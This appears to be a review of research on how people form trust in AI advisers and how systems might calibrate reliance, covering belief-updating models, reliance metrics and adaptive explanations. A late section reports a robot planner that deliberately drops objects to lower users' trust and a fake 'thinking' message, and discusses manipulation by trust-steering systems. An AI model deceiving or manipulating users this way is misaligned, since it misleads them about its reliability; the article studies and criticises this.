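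Few studies have tested such combined models with automation or AI advice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) came close, but it didn't set people's priors by telling them the AI's accuracy. In the study, 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy varied by task. People's beliefs moved in the right direction after each outcome, but at about half the Bayesian rate. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they accepted its output.

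The same person could learn this slowly and still react faster than the beta-binomial rule predicts, as people did in the ship task. With a flat prior, the rule moves an estimate a third of the way towards the first outcome and a twelfth of the way towards the tenth. Someone who always moves a tenth of the way is slower than the rule for the first seven outcomes and faster from the ninth onwards. The number of trials could therefore explain the difference, since participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues had 30 trials spread over three tasks, while the students in the ship task classified at least 120 vessels.

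### Instructions as starting memories

Instance-based models have no starting estimate to set, so a modeller has to turn a description into memories. Blaha and colleagues gave their simulated users three starting memories, which paired the best cues with a working assistant, the worst cues with a failing one, and average cues with the commander. The researchers note that people could form such memories from a little practice or by thinking about the instructions, and their participants had both instructions and practice.

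Because each memory includes the situation, these models can store a warning about when a system fails, which a simple count of successes and failures can't. A statement like "90% reliable" is harder to turn into memories. A modeller might add nine memories of success and one of failure. With a decay rate of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, those ten memories have 22% of the weight after 20 outcomes and 5% after 100. If the modeller adds a single memory instead, it has only 3% after 20 outcomes, and the user behaves almost as if they had never read the statement. The theory doesn't specify how many memories a sentence creates, so it can fit either result.

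### Two estimates and a weight

A model can also keep the two sources apart and combine them at each choice:

V(t) = wD + (1 − w)E(t)

D is the value of an option according to its description, E(t) is the value learned from experience so far, and *w* is the weight of the description. A prior loses influence as outcomes accumulate, but D keeps its influence unless *w* falls. If *w* is 0.23, someone who reads "90%" but observes 60% will estimate 67% after 20 cases and after 2,000. The permanent expectation in Hu and colleagues' model works in much the same way.

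Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011), in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, concluded that *w* is effectively zero once people get feedback. In their study, people seemed to neglect the descriptions in both simple and complex problems. An instance-based model and a reinforcement-learning model, which learns the value of each option from its payoffs, reproduced the choices using only observed outcomes.

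However, the descriptions in that study matched the outcomes. If a system described as "90% reliable" is right 90% of the time, every value of *w* gives an estimate of 90%, so neglect and equal weighting look the same. *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2016) therefore used descriptions that were sometimes false. Participants chose 100 times between a button that always paid 2 points and a risky button that paid more or nothing. After each choice they saw what both buttons had paid. The risky button had no label, a label giving its true chance of paying, or a false label. The instructions warned that actual frequencies might differ from the labels.

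The table shows how often people chose the risky button in their last 20 choices.

| Risky payoff | True chance | Chance on false label | No label | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80% | 20% | 90% | 94% | 80% |
| 5 points | 20% | 80% | 16% | 21% | 31% |
| 6 points | 80% | 40% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| 6 points | 40% | 80% | 52% | 60% | 75% |
| 4 points | 40% | 20% | 37% | 41% | 26% |
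| 4 points | 20% | 40% | 11% | 15% | 10% |

True labels had little effect on choices, as Lejarraga and Gonzalez had found. False labels moved choices towards the label in four of the six rows. In the other two rows, one button was so much better that nearly everyone had settled on it.

These results rule out a model in which the label only sets the starting value of a delta rule. At the learning rate that Weiss-Cohen and colleagues estimated, 0.08, a starting value would have about 0.1% of its weight left after 80 outcomes. A prior worth about 27 observations would last longer, with 57% of the weight after 20 outcomes and 23% after 90, but the label's effect should still shrink during the session. For the 6-point button with a 40% chance, the effect barely shrank. The false label raised risky choices by 24 percentage points over all 100 choices and by 23 over the last 20. Weiss-Cohen and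 colleagues didn't fit a model with only a prior, so their comparison doesn't exclude one.

The labels also stayed on the buttons, so participants could reread them before every choice, whereas a user may see an AI tool's stated accuracy only once. But Weiss-Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Barron, Leider and Stack in which a description that people saw only briefly also had a lasting influence.

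Their model comparison clearly favoured giving the label some weight. The average BIC was 503 for a model that ignored the label, 425 for one that gave it a fixed weight (fitted at 0.23), and 417 for one in which the weight is the probability that the label is true, given the outcomes so far. They fitted all three models to group averages rather than to individuals.

To see how a changing weight works, suppose the user who read "90% reliable" was 95% sure that the statement was true, and otherwise thought every level of reliability equally likely. After 12 correct answers in 20, the probability that the statement is true falls to 12%, and the estimated reliability is 0.63. A model that counts the statement as 50 observations gives 0.81 for the same record, because it doesn't include the possibility that the statement is false.

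In the fitted version, the weight started at 1 and settled between 0.15 and 0.30 when the label conflicted with the outcomes. Much of that fall seems to come from the model's assumption that a label can become true or false from one trial to the next. With the estimated rates of 17% and 36%, the weight would drop to about 0.32 within a few trials even if the outcomes gave no reason to doubt the label. The paper seems to define these two rates the wrong way round, since its definitions as written would give a weight of about 0.68.

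A third experiment tested whether people discount implausible labels. The risky button paid 4 points half the time for all 240 participants, but the chance stated on the label varied. With the true label of 50%, participants chose the risky button in 48% of the last 20 choices. A label of 25% lowered this to 33%, but a label of 1% lowered it only to 41%. A label of 75% raised it to 57%, and one of 99% raised it only to 52%. If people gave the label a fixed weight or treated it as a fixed number of imagined observations, the more extreme labels should have had the larger effects. However, the published effect sizes imply that the statistical tests treated all of a person's 20 choices as independent, which overstates the certainty that the more extreme labels had smaller effects.

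The weight people give to a description may also depend on the task. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2018) found in *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* that descriptions had little influence in simple tasks, where people learned quickly from outcomes. Descriptions had more influence in harder tasks, but less when the task was too complicated to describe briefly. A weight estimated from a simple two-button task may therefore be too low for a medical aid whose errors take months to learn but whose accuracy can be described in one sentence.

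The timing of a description also matters. In other experiments by Barron and colleagues, which Shlomi summarises, people made 100 choices and read a warning about a rare large loss either before the first choice or after the fiftieth. In the second half, those who had read it at the start took the risky option about 25% more often. This difference did not appear when people spent the first half only watching outcomes. A model that uses a fixed weight or a count of observations needs an extra assumption, such as a habit formed by earlier choices, to produce an effect of timing.

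In organisations, description and experience may be split between people, for example when a manager has read the supplier's figures and an operator has used the system. *When Experience Meets Description* studied pairs in which one person had read about a risk and the other had experienced it. The pairs reached joint decisions through mutual concessions and came closer to the normative standard than individuals did.

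### When a description changes only what people say

A model can also use the weighted average of description and experience to predict trust ratings, while using experience alone to predict choices. This would reproduce Chen and colleagues' phishing result, in which a description raised only subjective trust.

A strict version of this design can't be right, because people who have never used a system have only the description to go on. In the first experiment by Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, some participants saw only the labels and made a single choice, which the computer repeated 100 times. About 67% chose the risky button when its label gave an 80% chance, and 20% chose it when the label gave a 20% chance. Among people who had both true labels and feedback, including the label in the model improved its fit by 39% over the first five choices and by 0.1% over the last 80.

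It is more plausible that descriptions lose their influence on choices faster than on ratings. The third experiment offers some support. After the last choice, the researchers hid the labels and asked participants how often each button had paid. Estimates for the risky button rose with the percentage on its label, though less steeply at the extremes. However, a 1% label affected choices less than a 25% label did. Estimates and choices were still correlated across individuals, at 0.50.

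Experience can also change behaviour without adding information. In a study by Newell and Rakow, which Shlomi describes, people knew that a fair die had four black faces and two white ones. The best strategy was to predict black every time, and people came closer to it when they saw the result of each roll. They learned nothing new about the die from the rolls, so feedback probably changed how they used a probability they already knew. If the same happens with automation, experience could affect reliance more than description does, even when both produce the same estimate of reliability.

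### An experiment that would separate the designs

Each existing experiment lacks something needed to tell these designs apart. The speed-dating experiment varied stated and observed accuracy independently, but workers learned the observed accuracy from a single score. The button experiments recorded every choice, but collected estimates at most once. The ship task recorded estimates and choices on every trial, but the only stated reliability, 90%, matched the aid's initial performance.

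A better experiment would give people an aid for at least 100 cases. Some would read that it is right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and others would get no description. The aid would actually be right in either 60% or 90% of cases, regardless of what they read. On each case, participants would give their own answer and their confidence in it, estimate the aid's reliability, see its advice and decide whether to follow it. They would then see the correct answer, whether or not they had followed the advice. The task should leave them about 75% sure of their own answers, so that a described reliability of 90% favours following the aid and one of 60% favours overruling it.

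The table shows the predicted gap, in percentage points, between the estimates of people who read "90%" and those of people who read "60%" when both groups see the same outcomes and have no earlier beliefs about the aid.

| How the statement enters the model | Before the first case | After 20 cases | After 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior worth 10 observations | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Prior worth 50 observations | 30 | 21 | 10 |
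| Starting value of a delta rule (rate 0.1) | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Ten starting memories | 30 | 7 | 2 |
| Separate estimate with a fixed weight of 0.23 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A model with ten starting memories and a model with a fixed weight predict the same gap after 20 cases, so the experiment has to record estimates at the start and much later. Including a group that reads "75%" would test whether people discount implausible statements. If the weight is constant, reading "90%" should raise estimates above those of the "60%" group by twice as much as reading "75%" does. If people discount claims that conflict with what they see, reading "90%" should raise estimates by less than twice as much when the aid is right only 60% of the time.

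If a description affects only ratings, people who give the same rating should behave differently depending on what they read. Suppose two people both rate the aid as 70% reliable, but one read "90%" and the other "60%". The description raised the first person's rating and lowered the second's, so the first person saw the aid perform worse and should follow its advice less often. If the description changes a single belief that guides both ratings and choices, the two should follow the advice equally often.

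Some participants should make choices without giving estimates, because people asked for a number on every case might base their choices on that number. Half the participants should see the statement throughout and the others only once, to distinguish the effect of a lasting belief from the effect of rereading.

If the estimates in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need about 130 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gap. They would need far more people to find evidence that a description leaves behaviour unchanged, because detecting an effect on choices as small as the one in the speed-dating experiment takes about 540 per group.

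## How can these models help people rely on AI advice when they should?

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Users can't do this perfectly, because anyone who always knew whether the advice was right wouldn't need it. But they can follow the AI on the kinds of cases where it is more accurate than they are.

Suppose a task has two possible answers and the user's errors are unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. As in the earlier rule for learning without feedback, the chance that it is the AI is:

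P(AI right | disagreement) = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

Here *a* is the user's accuracy and *b* is the AI's accuracy on cases of that kind. The result is above 50% only when *b* is greater than *a*. If following wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, the user gains by following the AI only on the kinds of cases where the AI is more accurate.

For example, suppose a user is right 75% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right 75% of the time. But suppose the AI is right on only 60% of hard cases, while the user is still right on 75% of them. When they disagree on a hard case, the AI is right only 33% of the time, so a user who goes by the overall figure will follow it and usually be wrong.

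Suppose an AI is right on 90% of all cases but only 60% of the hard ones, which make up a fifth of the total. It must then be right on 97.5% of the others. A user who always follows the AI is right 90% of the time. A user who follows it except on hard cases, and gets 75% of those right, is right 93% of the time overall. Real tasks can have this structure. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an image-classification task in which people did better than the AI on some images and worse on others.

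### Knowing where the AI fails

Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) note in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* that an AI with a 90% success rate may get one class of cases systematically wrong. A user who believes that this AI is right 90% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust on average, but still can't tell when to overrule it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies how people form a mental model of an AI's *error boundary*, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In one example, a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital always errs on young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who has noticed this can ignore the program's advice for those patients and use it for everyone else.

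To test how people learn such patterns, the researchers had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers play an assembly-line game. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Workers could accept its answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that did the job correctly but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only on objects where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. After each choice, workers saw the result.

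Workers gradually learned when to overrule Marvin. One worker, whose version failed on small circles, first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and finally realised that colour didn't matter. Most of the mistakes came before about the 45th object.

Systems with the same accuracy led to different scores, depending on how easy their errors were to predict. Workers earned less when the errors followed two rules instead of one, and generally also when the objects had more visible features. They could still learn a pattern when Marvin was sometimes right about objects in the problem group. But when it also failed at random on 15% of the objects outside the group, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed near 50%.

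The payments may partly explain that last result. With those random failures, accepting an answer outside the problem group earned an average of only 1 cent instead of 4, so workers had less reason to learn the pattern. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

### Scoring reliance case by case

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. Ten of them used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, or close variants. Both require the user to answer before and after seeing the advice:

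relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected by switching to right advice / all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

If the user is right 75% of the time and the AI 90%, as before, they will disagree in about 60 of 200 cases. The AI will be right in 45 of these and the user in 15. The table compares three users.

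| User | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right when they disagreed | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| Follows 40 of 45 right answers and rejects 9 of 15 wrong ones | 89% | 60% | 82% | 92% |

Someone who always follows the AI scores zero on self-reliance. But if nothing distinguishes the AI's good advice from its bad advice, nobody could do better than by always following it. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a user made an avoidable mistake. A fairer test would compare users with the best result anyone could get from the same information.

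Another ten studies in the review used an older approach based only on the advice and the final answer. Under this approach, a user who gives a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same one and sticks with it counts as over-relying, although the advice may have changed nothing. The remaining two studies examined whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

Even measures with the same name can differ. Raees and Papangelis calculate over-reliance by dividing the number of right answers abandoned for wrong advice by the number of times the user's first answer disagreed with the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) divides only by the disagreements in which the AI was wrong. The user who always follows the AI has an over-reliance of 25% by the first formula and 100% by the second, so readers can't compare figures from different papers without checking the definitions.

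Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose measuring trust, reliance and system capability on scales that let researchers divide one by another. They planned a game in which people hand over part of a sorting job to a robot that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. Matching reliance to capability makes sense for work that people can divide this way, but it works badly for single answers. In the example, a user who followed the 90% accurate AI in a random 90% of disagreements would be right in 70% of them, while one who always followed it would be right in 75%.

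### Closing the loop

A trust model can also help while someone is using a system. The system estimates the user's trust and compares it with its own reliability on the current kind of case. If the user's trust is too high or too low, the system changes what it shows, observes what the user does next and updates its estimate. Engineers call this a closed loop because each result affects the next adjustment. Lebiere and colleagues proposed a similar system based on a model of memory, so the model doesn't need a trust variable.

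For instance, an AI might be right on 60% of hard cases while the model estimates that the user expects 85%. The system could then add a warning to its advice on hard cases. If the user starts to overrule that advice, the estimate falls and the system can make the warning less prominent. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing calibration requires independent evidence of the AI's performance. If the system compared trust with an inflated accuracy figure, it would make people rely on the AI too much.

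Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that takes a person's trust into account when planning its actions. The robot and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and pick the object up. A bottle earns the team 1 point, and dropping one loses nothing. The team earns 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely, loses 9 if it drops the glass, and gets nothing if the person steps in. Letting the robot move the glass gains points on average only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

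The researchers estimated how trust changes from 222 people who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

T(t+1) = αₑT(t) + βₑ + noise

The values αₑ and βₑ depend on whether the robot succeeded, failed or was interrupted by the person. During the task, the robot infers the person's trust from whether they step in, as OPTIMo does. It then chooses its actions with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a method for planning when an important quantity is hidden. The method accounts for both an action's immediate reward and its effect on trust, which influences later rewards.

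The robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until it estimated that trust was high enough. Suppose a wary person would let the robot take the glass 40% of the time at first, but 80% of the time after watching it move three bottles. If the robot never drops anything, waiting raises the expected value of the glass from 1.2 to 2.4 points. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 working with a real robot, participants stepped in significantly less than they did with a robot that ignored trust and reached for the glass first.

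The robot always succeeded in those experiments. For a robot likely to drop the glass, the same method sometimes chose to drop a bottle on purpose so that people would trust it less. Suppose the robot would drop the glass nine times out of ten, so each attempt loses the team 7.8 points on average. If dropping a bottle reduces the chance that the person lets the robot try the glass from 80% to 50%, the team loses 1 point for the bottle but avoids losing about 2.3 points on average, which leaves it about 1.3 points better off.

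*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a similar hidden trust state to plan a robot's route. The trust estimate depends on the incidents the robot meets, how well the robot handles them and whether the person takes over.

### Changing the amount of information

An adviser can change how much information it gives, even though it can't gain trust by choosing an easier object first. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) tested varying the information in a game in which people searched buildings for gunmen with advice from a robot. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour. In light armour it took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were present, so light armour was the better choice only when the chance of gunmen was below 20%. The best choice depended on how much time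 each kind of mistake would lose, as well as on which answer was likelier to be right.

The robot either gave only its finding and a recommendation, or added information such as a bar showing how much danger it detected. More information can help people judge a recommendation, but it takes time and effort to process. The model therefore has two hidden states, trust and workload, each either low or high. It estimates trust from whether people follow the recommendation and workload from how long they take to respond, then sets how much information to show next. The researchers compared three such policies with a system that didn't adapt, and concluded that adjusting the amount of information can optimise the team's performance.

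The model assumes that people at a given level of trust are equally likely to accept either recommendation. But wrongly accepting advice to wear heavy armour wastes only 4 seconds, while wrongly accepting advice to wear light armour adds 16. A cautious person might accept the first and reject the second at the same level of trust, but the model would have to attribute the difference to a change in trust.

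*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) looks for poor reliance instead of estimating trust on a scale. In its experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, whose automatic inspection could become less reliable depending on the weather. Someone who keeps using automatic inspection when they could do better themselves probably over-trusts the drone, and someone who keeps inspecting by hand when the drone would do better probably under-trusts it. In either case, the system gives one of four types of cue to reconsider. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, giving cues only when needed improved both trust and team performance. A later method, Pred-RC, predicts how likely the user is to rely on the system with and without a cue, and uses the difference to decide whether to show one.

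This approach avoids much of the difficulty of measuring trust, but it requires knowing how well the user would do alone. Its inferences can also be wrong when the user's behaviour has a cause other than trust. For example, a tired operator might leave a mediocre inspection system on without trusting it.

### Explanations for low trust, doubts for high trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested a simple way to adapt AI advice to trust. Participants answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. People with at least an undergraduate degree answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four diagnoses. Without advice, the first group was right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The researchers simulated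 most of the AI advice, which was right 71% of the time when its confidence was well calibrated and 64% when it was overconfident.

Without any adaptation, people followed the AI more when they had just reported higher trust. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Correlations between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, but they come from averages at each trust level, so a trust rating would predict a particular decision much less well.

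In the next experiments, the AI added a short explanation in favour of its answer when trust was below 5. This reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, such as an alternative diagnosis. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%. Each intervention also reduced the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance, so the drop in one was larger than any rise in the other.

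Showing supporting explanations all the time made the doctors' final decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations came across many misleading ones and stopped trusting them.

A pause could also help. In the science task with calibrated advice, making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before their final answer reduced inappropriate reliance. Showing people with low trust a 10-second message that the AI was thinking had little effect. The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, but the weak effect of the "thinking" message suggests that the explanations' content mattered too.

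The last experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the science questions. Thirty people received adapted advice and another thirty did not. The table shows the results at moments of low or high trust.

| Measure | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct (trust below 5 or above 8) | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected (trust below 5) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
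| Wrong advice accepted (trust above 8) | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These comparisons are probably somewhat biased. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, but an explanation can change a person's later trust, and therefore who counts as having low or high trust. The results for all disagreements avoid this problem. They also favoured adaptation in nearly all the tests with simulated advice, but the improvements were smaller.

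The system also skipped the step in the loop that compares trust with reliability. A trust score of 9 led to a counter-explanation no matter how accurate the AI was. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be appropriate when the AI is much more accurate than the user. In most of their experiments, the AI and the user were about equally accurate, so people gained little by following the AI every time. With a much better AI, giving counter-explanations when trust is high could lead people to reject correct answers.

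### Better descriptions and better practice

Some ways to improve reliance don't need a running estimate of the user's trust. One is to state the AI's accuracy for different types of case. Stated accuracies usually change behaviour only a little, but users also need more than a single overall figure to decide whether to follow the AI when they disagree with it. If a doctor who is right 75% of the time reads that an AI is "right 90% of the time overall, but 60% on blurred scans", the doctor can follow it on clear scans and not on blurred ones.

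Such a description helps only if users can recognise the difficult cases. Bansal and colleagues note that an AI may use information its users can't see, so its errors can look random to them. They suggest explaining the error boundary directly, but their experiment didn't test this. They also recommend that developers consider how predictable each model's errors are when choosing between models. In the earlier example, a user who knew which cases were hard reached 93% accuracy with an AI that was right 90% of the time. With an AI that was right 92% of the time but made its errors at random, the same user could reach only 92%.

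Updating an AI can make its description or a user's experience with it out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which replacing an AI with a more accurate version could make the human-AI team perform worse, because the new version made mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

Practice with feedback lets people find the error boundary, but they may learn it slowly from ordinary use. In 20 typical cases from the example, a user would see about four hard ones, and the AI would fail on one or two of them. Twenty hard cases would include about eight failures. However, someone who practised only on hard cases might conclude that the AI is right just 60% of the time on all cases. Trainers could include easy cases for contrast and state the overall accuracy, so that people learn where to be careful without rejecting the AI altogether.

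That risk seems real. Raees and Papangelis list an experiment in which debugging an AI harmed people's appropriate reliance on it, and give "poor impression" as the reason. They rate second opinions and *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept advice, as helpful. They found no effect from showing the AI's uncertainty or from two common kinds of explanation. Each rating rests on only one to three studies, so none is settled.

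Feedback can also vary in detail. Fer and colleagues had 53 people look for soldiers in images over five sessions. The day after each session, one group received overall scores for themselves and the AI, while another saw six of the cases again with the correct answers and an explanation of the AI's judgement. The more detailed feedback could help people learn where the AI fails, but Fer and colleagues designed the study to predict trust ratings and didn't report which kind of feedback led to better reliance.

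### Can a system know how much someone trusts it?

Participants in *Adjust for Trust* reported their trust after every question, which few people would do at work. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried five ways to estimate trust from earlier interactions, including a delta rule. For people whose data they hadn't used to set up the methods, the estimates correlated with reported trust at 0.25 to 0.51.

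The methods were poor at finding the moments when the system should step in. They scored no higher than 0.50 for either low or high trust on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A method would score 0.50 if it found half of the low-trust moments and half of its reports were false alarms. A system that relied on such a method would often give explanations to the wrong people, and might lose much of the benefit of adapting.

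A better result from Fer and colleagues shows why this problem is hard. Their best model explained about 70% of the variance in trust ratings. A version with nearly the same accuracy explained only 52% without each person's initial trust rating, and 61% without the participant's identity. They also trained the model on other ratings from the same people they tested it on, and left out the first session, when trust varied most. The model may therefore work well for familiar users with stable opinions, but they have not shown that it can estimate a new user's trust.

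Better data could help. Models with a hidden trust state estimate trust mainly from whether people follow the advice, but four of the five methods that Srinivasan and Thomason tried didn't use this information. A system could also ask users to rate their trust from time to time, as in Guo and Yang's drone experiment. Measuring physiological signals doesn't interrupt the user, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues warn that the meaning of these signals depends heavily on the task.

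A system can also avoid the problem by adapting to the case instead of the person. If it is known to be often wrong on blurred scans, it can show a warning with every blurred scan, regardless of its estimate of the user's trust. Users might start to ignore a warning they see too often, but a wrong estimate of their trust couldn't prevent them from seeing it.

### Help or manipulation?

A system that can estimate and change a user's trust could also use this ability against the user. A company that earns money when people use its AI adviser might want the adviser to sound more convincing whenever a customer has doubts. Even well-meant methods can deceive people. The robot that drops a bottle on purpose gives a false impression of how well it handles bottles, and the message that the AI was "thinking" appeared when it was doing no extra reasoning.

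Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues used deliberate failures because their robot arm couldn't talk. An AI adviser can tell users that it is likely to be wrong, so the same reason wouldn't justify deliberate failures. Srinivasan and Thomason say that their explanations aren't meant to force a choice on anyone, and recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust. But disclosure may not be enough. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot was just as persuasive when people knew that the bank behind it had an interest in their choice.

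Measures of appropriate reliance offer a further check. An honest explanation should help people accept right advice without much increasing how often they accept wrong advice. If an intervention raises relative AI reliance but lowers relative self-reliance by as much, it has only made people more compliant. Outsiders can check this only if companies publish both figures, and companies can calculate them only where someone knows the right answers. An intervention can pass this check and still be deceptive, so its content must also be true.

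### Beyond thirty questions

Most of the evidence comes from short experiments under favourable conditions. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* answered 30 questions and always learned the right answer. Many people who use AI never find out whether its advice was right, so neither they nor the system would get the feedback this kind of loop needs. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used simulated AI. They also found that few studies tracked how reliance changed over time.

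The results with doctors and with a real language model are encouraging, but they don't show whether the effects last. People who think about an explanation in the first week may click past it by the tenth. Researchers could find out by continuing the same comparison for months and testing people on cases with known answers.

They would also have to keep measuring how well people do without AI, because long use of it may weaken the skills people need to overrule it. Suppose a user's own accuracy on hard cases falls from 75% to 55%, while the AI still gets 60% of them right. Following the AI on hard cases is now the better choice, so the user's reliance looks appropriate, even though they get only 60% of those cases right with the AI's help and used to get 75% right alone.
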